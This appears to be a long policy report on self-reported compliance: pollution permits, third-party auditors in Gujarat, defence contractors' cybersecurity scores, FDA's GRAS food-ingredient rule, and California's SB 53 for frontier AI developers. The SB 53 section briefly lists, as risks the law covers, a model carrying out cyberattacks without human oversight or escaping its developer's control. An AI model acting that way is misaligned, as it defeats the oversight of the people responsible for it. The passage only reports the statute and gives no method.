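The Supreme Court narrowed citizen suits later in 1987 in *Gwaltney*, a case about a meat-packing plant. It held that citizens could not sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that were wholly in the past, although the government still could. The Ninth Circuit then reconsidered Union Oil's case. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of Cal* (1988), it reinstated its ruling on condition that the Sierra Club could prove that violations were continuing or reasonably likely to recur.

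### Environment Texas v. ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil's complex in Baytown, Texas, contains a refinery and two chemical plants, and some homes are within 2,000 yards of its fence. Texas rules require the company to document incidents that violate its air permits and to report some of them to the state.

Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in December 2010. During the case, the company formally accepted spreadsheets listing thousands of violations between October 2005 and September 2013. In the Fifth Circuit's *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil Corporation* (2024), Judge Davis notes that the violations averaged more than one a day and released nearly ten million pounds of pollutants. The case took more than 14 years, although nobody disputed that history.

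| Year | Decision | Days of violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Trial court finds that citizens can sue over very few of the violations | A few | None |
| 2016 | Appeals court finds this too narrow and returns the case | | |
| 2017 | Trial court rules again | 16,386 | $19.95 million |
| 2020 | Appeals court asks which violations the groups can trace to their members' injuries | | |
| 2021 | Trial court applies that test | 3,651 | $14.25 million |
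| 2022 | Appeals court panel upholds the 2021 judgment | | $14.25 million |
| 2024 | Full appeals court upholds the 2021 judgment | | $14.25 million |
| 2025 | US Supreme Court refuses to hear the case | | $14.25 million |

The eight years contained fewer than 3,000 days, so the larger totals must count separate violations on the same day.

The total fell in 2021 because of standing, the constitutional rule that claimants must show their own injury, trace it to the defendant's conduct and show that the court's order would probably help. The groups relied on members who lived, worked or spent their free time near the complex. ExxonMobil replied that these members had linked their injuries to only five incidents, covering 40 days, and that the company had already dealt with the causes. It also argued that the emissions were unavoidable, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

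The full Fifth Circuit ended its part of the dispute on 11 December 2024 with a short unsigned order, in which it complained about the delay and did not settle the argument over standing. Jaffe (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Really Doesn't Want to Decide*, counts nine of the 17 judges in favour of affirming, but only one who agreed with the 2021 judgment. Seven preferred the original $19.95 million penalty. The Supreme Court turned down ExxonMobil's petition on 30 June 2025, as Maize reported for the industry website Energy Central.

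Environment Texas calls the penalty the largest a court has imposed in a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act, but it is a small sum for one of the world's biggest oil companies. It comes to about $1.50 for each pound of pollution in the spreadsheets, and it goes to the US Treasury, not to the people living nearby. Probably few local groups could afford to pursue a case for so long.

### What made the reports enforceable

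Both lawsuits challenged a company that reported its own pollution, not the self-reporting system. Neither company asked a court to abolish the system, and the environmental groups depended on it. The groups could use the reports against the companies because the system combined a fixed numerical limit, a signed record, public access and a right to sue.

When a limit is numerical, a judge can compare two figures and does not have to decide whether the company behaved reasonably. Some limits are very exact. For example, a factory that continuously monitors the acidity of its wastewater may stray outside the permitted range for at most 7 hours and 26 minutes a month, or 1 per cent of a 31-day month. Union Oil's permit also banned visible oil in the water without setting a number, and the parties ended up arguing about which water the ban covered.

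The signature makes it harder for a company to disown the figures. The Ninth Circuit quoted the certification in full when it explained why Union Oil could not blame its reported violations on errors in its own sampling.

The Sierra Club could build its case without entering the refinery because its pollution reports were public. The Clean Water Act lets companies keep trade secrets confidential, but it expressly excludes discharge data from that protection.

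Citizens' right to sue matters most when the regulator is short of money or unwilling to act. Safe Harbor depended on the FTC and a few other bodies, which seldom acted on breaches of the privacy principles. Citizens can enforce a factory's permit themselves, although *Gwaltney* and the rules on standing limit which reported violations they can sue over.

### Doubtful measurements

A court can enforce a limit only as well as the company measures its pollution. EPA's training course warns that factories may use poor methods, falsify records or take samples only on their best days. Picking the best days is easiest with a "grab" sample, which takes no more than 15 minutes. Permit writers can ask for a composite of many samples taken over a day, or for continuous monitoring, but not every pollutant has an approved continuous method. The Union Oil rule may add to the problem, because a company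 that can't dispute a bad result has more reason to avoid recording one.

Air pollution reports may involve no measurement. If the underlying rule does not require periodic testing, the permit regulations allow suitable record-keeping instead. A company might record how much fuel it burned and calculate its emissions from that.

Calculated figures are especially unreliable for methane, the main component of natural gas, because much of it escapes through leaks and faulty equipment. Operators have often estimated leaks by counting valves and other parts and multiplying by an average rate. Alvarez and colleagues (*Science*, 2018) estimated the American oil and gas industry's total methane emissions for 2015 from site measurements, which they checked against aircraft observations. Their figure was about 60 per cent above EPA's, and they thought the official methods probably missed emissions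 from malfunctioning equipment. Sherwin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) used about a million aerial measurements in six regions and found average emissions roughly three times the government's estimate, with very large differences between regions.

Both studies compared their measurements with national estimates, which rely only partly on company reports, so neither study shows that any particular company lied. A company can follow the prescribed method exactly and still report far less methane than it emits.

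### The greenhouse gas reporting programme

About 8,200 large emitters report to EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). The programme requires companies to report their emissions but does not limit them, so reporting a large number breaks no rule and gives a company's neighbours no grounds to sue.

Congress had planned to charge oil and gas companies for some of their methane emissions, which would have given them a financial reason to report lower emissions. In July 2025 it postponed the charge, which will now apply only to emissions from 2034 onwards (EPA 2026).

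The reporting itself may now stop. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end it permanently for 46 of the 47 categories of emitters. In the remaining category, oil and gas, local gas distribution would also stop reporting permanently, according to EPA, and the other nine segments would not report again until 2034. EPA has not made a final decision, but it has postponed the deadline for 2025 figures twice. On 8 October 2026 it moved the date from 30 October to 10 March 2027, explaining on its reporting website that companies could then benefit from any changes made in the meantime.

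Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* reports that some businesses have asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme, because they use its figures to comply with foreign rules and to show that their products have a low carbon intensity. The oil and gas industry has tried to weaken the methane rules while keeping the wider system, according to Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*. Some states are expanding their own reporting requirements.

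### The Gujarat experiment

A government that distrusts companies' figures can require an outside auditor to take the readings. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996 for plants with high pollution potential, after its High Court concluded that ordinary inspections were failing. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether the auditors told the truth and whether different incentives would change their behaviour.

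Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, much as organic farms choose and pay their certifiers. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and they allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings and having a laboratory analyse them. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

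The experiment ran for two years with the regulator's co-operation and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
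- An independent technical agency returned to a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the readings at the same places. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat check was 20 per cent, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

Towards the end of the second year, the same agencies also made unannounced checks at a random sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

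Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than a suspiciously low reading. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance, which implies a rate of about 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so it can't be simply that the new system had more honest auditors.

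The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk.

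The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, randomly assigning auditors might have achieved little without the repeat checks, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still have invented the figures. The researchers found some evidence that the accuracy payments improved reporting in the second year, but they had not randomised that change separately.

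The results come from one Indian state and may not carry over to other industries or countries. The experiment compared two kinds of outside audit and included no plants that measured their own pollution, so it can't show whether the old audits were better than the self-reporting used in the United States. They may have been worse, since auditors in Gujarat risked losing a client if they refused to write a false report, and American plant managers risk prison if they sign one.

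## Defence contractors: self-scored cybersecurity

US defence contractors score their own cybersecurity and report the result to the Defense Department. A false score can cost a contractor a lot of money, because American fraud law offers employees a financial reward for exposing it. The department spent years preparing outside checks for contractors that handle sensitive information, then suspended them in July 2026, four months before they were due to begin.

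### The 110 requirements and the score

Contractors often hold information that is not secret but could help a foreign government, such as technical data about a weapon. The US government calls this controlled unclassified information. A standard contract clause requires any contractor that keeps such information on its own systems to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards agency. The requirements include rules on who can log in, how the company handles portable drives and what it does after an attack.

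A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by one, three or five points, depending on how serious the gap is, and the lowest possible score is −203. The company usually assesses itself and enters the result in a Defense Department database that is closed to the public.

A rule that took effect on 30 November 2020 made scores a condition of new contracts. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), the rule did not apply to existing contracts unless the department extended them. Before the rule, the department often had little more to rely on than the contractor's signature on the contract.

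### The 2019 audit

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) had already tested how reliable that signature was. The department's internal auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, then excluded 17 because their contracts had expired or they had no controlled information on their own systems. They examined the remaining nine, plus one from an earlier audit, and found security problems at all ten.

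At least seven contractors did not fully enforce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Seven did not enforce strong passwords, and six were slow to fix weaknesses in their networks. One company's system administrator said multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, although the company had signed a contract that required it.

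The auditors examined only ten companies, not chosen at random, so their results cannot be used to estimate how many of the 12,075 fell short. Their findings about the department itself are more damaging. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before or after awarding a contract. They also did not always know which contracts involved controlled information, so they could not always tell which companies to check.

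### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out what the company admitted. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

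A company that scores 104 has failed at most six requirements. No single failure deducts more than five points, so a company that scores −142 has failed at least 51.

MORSECORP also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for its systems until January 2021, and that it had used an outside e-mail host without making sure the host met the government's requirements. It agreed to pay $4.6 million in a settlement announced on 26 March 2025.

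The admitted facts do not show whether anyone at the company knew in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. A careless assessment could have produced the same number. The company's failure to correct the score after July 2022 is much harder to excuse. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. A contractor can therefore face legal action over a score that began as an honest mistake if it learns the score is wrong and does not correct it.

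### How a false score becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law, makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability just by not checking whether its claims are true.

Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* that MORSECORP's right to payment depended partly on its compliance with the security rules. The Justice Department's case was that the company knew it had not complied and claimed payment anyway, so the false claims were its requests for payment rather than its security score. On this theory, a contractor can do the work the government ordered and still submit false claims, because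 the government was also paying for security.

The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented the MORSECORP whistleblower, puts that share at 15 to 30 per cent. The whistleblower, Kevin Berich, was the company's head of security and sued MORSECORP and its chief executive in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley (2025). He received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent.

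Safe Harbor relied on complaints from outsiders who could see very little, whereas a contractor's head of security can check the company's score against its network every day. SB 53 protects some staff at AI developers from retaliation, but a whistleblower may never work in the industry again, so paying them a share of the settlement goes further than protection alone.

In May 2025, Raytheon, its parent RTX and the cybersecurity company Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. In September, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over government allegations that it had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

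These sums are large enough to hurt a small company, but the chance of having to pay one still looks low. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's settlement as the ninth under a Justice Department initiative announced in 2021, and puts the two largest at $11 million each. Nine is very few for an initiative that covers federal contractors of every kind, although some investigations presumably end without an announcement.

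### CMMC: stricter checks for riskier information

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to catch false scores before the department awarded a contract. The department started the programme in 2019 and reworked it in 2021. It published the rule that put CMMC into contracts on 10 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and the first phase began two months later.

CMMC kept the existing security requirements but changed who checks them. More sensitive information was to require a more independent assessor. The table combines SecurityWeek's description of the design with the timetable that the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) gave before the suspension.

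| Level | Requirements | Planned assessor | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year | 10 November 2025 |
| 2: some controlled information | 110 | The contractor, every three years | 10 November 2025 |
| 2: most controlled information | 110 | An authorised private assessor, every three years | 10 November 2026 (suspended) |
| 3: controlled information that needs protection from advanced attackers | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | 10 November 2027 (suspended) |

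At Level 2, who did the assessment depended on the type of information a supplier handled. Suppliers handling anything in the "Defense" group of the government's registry needed an outside assessor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). The department expected 35 per cent of its suppliers to need one and 2 per cent to assess themselves at that level. It expected most of the others to stay at Level 1, where a false declaration puts less at risk. This is close to ACUS's recommendation that assessments be more independent as the risk rises.

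A senior company official must also affirm in the department's database that the company meets the requirements for its level. The affirmation is due after each assessment and every year, and a Level 2 self-assessment lapses if the company misses an annual one, according to the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO). Yearly affirmations matter because a network can change substantially in the three years between assessments. They also make it harder for the company to argue later that an old score had gone out of date.

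A contractor can win work at Level 2 without a perfect score. A score of 88 is enough for "conditional" status, according to *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* by the accounting firm BDO, and the company then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps. Level 1 has no grace period.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended the second and all later phases. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that it says were driving innovative companies out of defence work. A companion memo directed contracting officers to drop the outside assessments from new solicitations and remove them from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

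The 110 requirements, the self-assessments and the yearly affirmations remain. The department promised "select government-led assessments" but did not say how many. So for now, a company with sensitive weapons data can win a contract based on its own score, as MORSECORP could in 2021. The False Claims Act still applies if the score is false, but a suit can come only after the company has had the data.

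### Who was right about the cost?

The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, supported the pause. Its head, Kelly Loeffler, said that CMMC affected more than 100,000 small businesses and that compliance could cost a business nearly $600,000, according to GovConWire. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimated total of over $7 billion for small businesses. If that total covers the same 100,000 businesses, the average is about $70,000, so $600,000 must be near the top of the range.

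The cost has two parts, the assessor's fee and the work of meeting the security requirements. After the suspension, the department asked companies about both in a single question, which PreVeil, a seller of security software to contractors, quotes in its reply. But a company that holds controlled information had already agreed in its contracts to meet the requirements. The pause saves such a company the assessor's fee, and saves it the cost of meeting the requirements only if it goes on falling short of them without anyone noticing.

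The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were around 100 in May 2026, and that experts thought the department needed thousands to cut waiting times and fees. A company with excellent security could have lost a contract because no assessor was free. But a shortage is a reason to phase in the checks more slowly, perhaps starting with the most sensitive contracts, not to stop them all, as the department did.

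Contractors also complained that officials mark controlled information inconsistently, which leaves companies unsure what they must protect. The inspector general had found much the same problem in 2019.

The Cyber AB told the department that there is no substitute for third-party checks, though it has an obvious interest because it authorises the private assessors. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, has a different kind of interest because she has long been associated with CMMC. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, argues that this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The 2019 audit partly supports them, but it predates the scoring system and the Justice Department's cyber-fraud initiative, both of which gave contractors more reason to be careful.

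*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessed scores reached a record high in the summer of 2026, while contractors themselves doubted that the scores were accurate. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar gap in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security services to contractors and benefit from such worries. Surveys and rising average scores can't replace checking a random sample of scores against the networks they describe.

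### The review

The department gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes and asked companies for ideas, including greater use of self-attestation. It received over 1,100 responses. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who announced the pause, says more than half of respondents supported the pause. Companies that found CMMC expensive probably had the most reason to respond.

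Davies also objects that an assessment only shows a company's security on one day, while attacks change constantly. She is right, but a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness. She wants more continuous assessment, and accepts that the department still has to work out how contractors will prove they follow the rules.

The task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by 27 October 2026, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). BDO reports that private assessors are still taking bookings, since a certificate may help a contractor stand out from competitors who have only scored themselves.

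## Food ingredients: a self-certification rule that a court upheld

Defence contractors have to report their scores to the government, but an American food company can decide that a new ingredient is safe and start selling it without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Advocacy groups challenged this rule in court and lost in 2021. The main pressure for change now comes from the government, which in August 2026 proposed requiring companies to report these decisions.

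### The exemption

Under the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, a company must prove that a new additive is safe, and FDA must approve it, before the company can put it in food. FDA must consider how much of the additive people will probably eat and its combined effect with related substances in their diet. Anyone harmed by the decision can object, ask for a public hearing and go to court.

The act exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al* (Broderick, 2021), the judgment that upheld the self-certification rule, gives vinegar, baking powder and many spices as examples. But companies have also used the exemption for newer ingredients, such as enzyme-treated pea protein.

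Long experience is enough evidence of safety only for substances that people were already eating before 1958. For anything else, FDA's rules require scientific evidence of the same quantity and quality as for an additive. The evidence must also be generally available, so a company can't rely only on studies in its confidential files. But the company itself decides whether it has met this standard. This is an extreme form of self-certification, because the company's conclusion takes effect even if it never tells anyone.

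FDA does invite companies to submit their conclusions. Companies could once petition FDA to confirm that a substance was GRAS, but each petition required a slow formal rulemaking, and FDA received only about eight a year between 1987 and 1996. In 1997 FDA proposed a rule replacing the petition with a simpler notice, and it used the notice for 19 years before making the rule final in August 2016. The notice describes the substance, how much of it people will consume and the evidence that it is safe. The company signs a statement that the notice is balanced and includes any unfavourable information known to the company.

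FDA normally replies within 180 days. It may say that it has no questions, or that the notice does not provide a sufficient basis for the company's conclusion. A company that expects the second answer can ask FDA to stop evaluating the notice, and FDA then publishes a letter saying it has stopped. The groups that sued complained that the rule did not prevent such a company from selling the ingredient anyway on its own judgment.

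*FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (Masterson, 2026) reports that companies filed about 34 GRAS notices a year with the FDA up to 2015 and now file about 50. Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have introduced without filing a notice.

### Who decides that an ingredient is safe

GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010) points out that companies could decide that an ingredient was GRAS without FDA's "approval or knowledge", and that the government had banned a few substances once considered GRAS. GAO recommended that every company making a GRAS decision give FDA basic information, such as the substance's identity and intended uses. It also wanted FDA to reduce conflicts of interest among the people who make the decisions, and it questioned how FDA could audit companies that did not have to keep records.

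FDA issued draft guidance on conflicts of interest in 2017 and reminded companies that the same scientific standard applied whether or not they sent a notice. It did not require notices. A 2020 review, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances*, found that FDA had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

Neltner and colleagues measured the conflicts of interest in a 2013 study of 451 notices that companies had sent to FDA. Broderick quotes their breakdown of who had judged the ingredients safe:

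| Who made the judgment | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer | 13.3% |
| An expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant | 64.3% |

The three groups add up to 100 per cent, so in every case the manufacturer had employed the assessors or had some part in choosing them. Broderick noted that the study defined a financial interest broadly. For the panel members, it was the prospect of joining more panels. This tie is weaker than a salary, but the prospect of being chosen again also seems to have swayed the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

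The study counted ties rather than mistakes, so it does not show that any of the 451 ingredients was dangerous. It also covered only companies that had chosen to notify FDA. Companies that did not may have used less careful assessors, but outsiders can't check. In 2014 FDA's deputy commissioner told *The Washington Post* that the agency did "not have the information to vouch for the safety" of many chemicals in food.

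### The unlawful-delegation argument

Five advocacy groups sued FDA in May 2017. In 2018 the judge dismissed three of them from the case because they had not shown a sufficient legal injury, according to *Secret GRAS rule* by CSPI, one of the three. The Center for Food Safety and the Environmental Defense Fund could continue because their members might be harmed. Judge Vernon Broderick of the federal court for the Southern District of New York ruled on 30 September 2021. The case is usually called *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* because Xavier Becerra was health secretary by then.

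The groups challenged the scheme itself and did not accuse any particular company of selling an unsafe ingredient. They mainly argued that Congress had made FDA responsible for food safety, and that FDA had unlawfully handed that duty to manufacturers, who could carry it out in secret.

American agencies may take advice from outsiders, but they can't delegate their decisions to them without permission from Congress. An agency breaks this rule if it lets an outsider decide almost entirely whether a legal requirement has been met, or if it gives up its "final reviewing authority". Courts worry that outsiders may not share the agency's aims, and that the public will not know whom to hold responsible.

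Broderick rejected the argument because the act had never required FDA to review GRAS conclusions in advance, so FDA had no such decision to delegate. He agreed with the government that companies would have had the same freedom if FDA had issued no rule.

Broderick relied on *Fund for Animals*, an appeals court ruling about cormorants. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had let state agencies and Native American tribes kill the birds to protect fish stocks without a permit each time. The appeals court allowed this because the law on migratory birds did not require a permit for each killing. The food groups replied that the wildlife service had kept some control before any birds were killed, whereas FDA might not learn of an ingredient until it was on sale. Broderick held that the appeals court had not made prior control a condition.

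FDA also kept the power to act after a company certifies a substance itself, whether or not the company sent a notice. It can send a warning letter, alert the public, formally declare that the substance is not GRAS or take enforcement action. Broderick cited FDA's final decision in 2015 that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were not GRAS. He also cited warning letters that FDA had sent to companies that added caffeine to alcoholic drinks. The companies stopped distributing the drinks after receiving the letters.

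Both examples involved ingredients that FDA already knew about, so they show that the agency can remove a well-known ingredient from the market, but not that it can find an unknown one. Broderick accepted that the groups had raised "legitimate concerns" about oversight and conflicts of interest. But the delegation test depends on whether an agency still has final authority, not on how often it can exercise it.

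### The argument about the act's meaning

The groups also argued that the act required companies to notify FDA. The act tells FDA to consider the combined effect of an additive and related substances in the diet, and FDA can't do this properly without knowing what is already in food. This is a good practical point, but Broderick thought Congress would have stated such an important duty explicitly.

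Broderick then applied *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. FDA had explained that compulsory notices would take staff time away from more important substances. The number of notices had risen under the voluntary system, and Congress had not made them compulsory in more than 60 years. Broderick found FDA's reading reasonable on these grounds and wrote that the remedy "lies with Congress, not me".

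Logan and Chan (2022), in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra*, consider the case important because it left the voluntary system in place. Part of the court's reasoning is now out of date because the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. A judge hearing the second argument today would have to decide independently what the act means, but the delegation ruling did not depend on *Chevron*.

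### Why this scheme survived and Safe Harbor did not

Both authorities had accepted companies' declarations without examining something important, but the laws the two courts applied required different things of them. The EU's highest court annulled Safe Harbor because the European Commission had not made the finding about American protection that EU law required. Congress, by contrast, let companies use GRAS ingredients without any finding by FDA.

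The European court also reviewed the authority's work strictly, whereas Broderick asked only whether FDA's reading of the act was reasonable.

Neither result depended on how many companies were telling the truth. The GRAS arrangement would probably do worse than Safe Harbor under the European court's test of effective detection and supervision. Safe Harbor had a public list of members that outsiders could check, while FDA has no complete list of GRAS ingredients. If Congress had required FDA to confirm each GRAS conclusion before a company could sell the ingredient, the voluntary rule would almost certainly have been unlawful, even if every company's science had been sound.

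### The 2026 proposal

On 10 March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told FDA to explore changing its rules "to eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", as quoted in Mondaq's *Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations*. FDA sent a draft to the White House that December and published it on 11 August 2026 as *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). Comments are due by 9 December 2026.

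The proposal would end much of the secrecy but not self-certification. Companies would have to send FDA a notice explaining why they consider a substance GRAS, unless FDA had already cleared it in some other way. For ingredients already on the market, they could send basic details instead of a full safety analysis. According to the law firm AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), a company with a valid basis for its conclusion could still sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while FDA was reviewing it. After a final rule took effect, companies would have 18 months to send full notices and a year to send the shorter ones.

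Failing to send a notice would not automatically make an ingredient unlawful. FDA would only consider the failure when choosing which ingredients to review, which is a weak threat to a company that hopes FDA will never learn of its ingredient. FDA would probably learn more about companies that already follow the law. That would still be useful, since acting FDA commissioner Kyle Diamantas told reporters that the agency lacks "a complete inventory" of substances in the food supply, according to Grocery Dive.

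FDA may not have the power to issue the rule. In 2016 it conceded that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require notices, although Food Safety Magazine points out that the agency also said such a requirement might still be lawful. FDA now relies partly on its general power to make rules for "efficient enforcement" of the act. In the 2021 case, it helped FDA that the act does not mention GRAS notices. Opponents of the new rule can cite the same omission, and since *Loper Bright* FDA can't count on judges to defer to its reading. AGG expects a significant legal challenge.

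Staffing is another difficulty. *RFK Jr’s food policy priorities need more resources to implement* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead FDA, said the agency needs more support to run a compulsory system. FDA had given much the same reason for keeping notices voluntary.

### Congress and New York

Congress could settle the question of authority by writing the requirement into the act. It had not passed earlier proposals to do so, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), and Kennedy has acknowledged that new legislation may be necessary. Chu's *Food industry lines up behind House bill to deflect RFK Jr* (2026) reports that makers of ultraprocessed food were instead lobbying for a draft bill by Representative Kat Cammack of Florida that would limit new regulations.

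New York came close to imposing its own disclosure requirement. Its bill would have made companies report GRAS ingredients they had not disclosed to FDA, along with the scientific basis for considering them safe, and the state would have published the information. The bill would also have banned three additives. The state Senate passed the final version 60 to 0 in March 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senate Bill 2025-S1239F* (2025), and the Assembly passed it 106 to 32 in April.

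Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. In her veto message, quoted in the Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026), she wrote that overseeing ingredients was "more appropriately the role of the federal government". She objected that the bill would cost the state millions of dollars it had not budgeted for, just as the federal government was starting to pursue many of the same aims. FDA's plan for compulsory notices was still a proposal, and a court might strike it down.

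## What AI developers must declare under the new laws

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they make safety decisions about their models, whereas an American food company can keep its safety decision about an ingredient secret. No official has to approve an AI developer's method or decision before a model's release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a comparable system with a stronger regulator.

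### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

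The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

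### Writing and following a framework

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must address. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches one, the risks of using models inside the company, and protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

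The developer decides what to promise on each subject. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum number of assessments. The developer must review the framework every year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully weaken a promise that has become inconvenient, although the change will be public.

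This is self-certification in which the company also writes the standard, as the government did for Energy Star.

### Reports on models and incidents

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, outsiders are not guaranteed a chance to object before the release.

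The law doesn't require a public report on a model that only the developer's own staff use. Instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones in most cases. They also warn that a company has a reason to make fewer or weaker assessments if it has to report only the ones it makes and no rule sets how thorough they must be.

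Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

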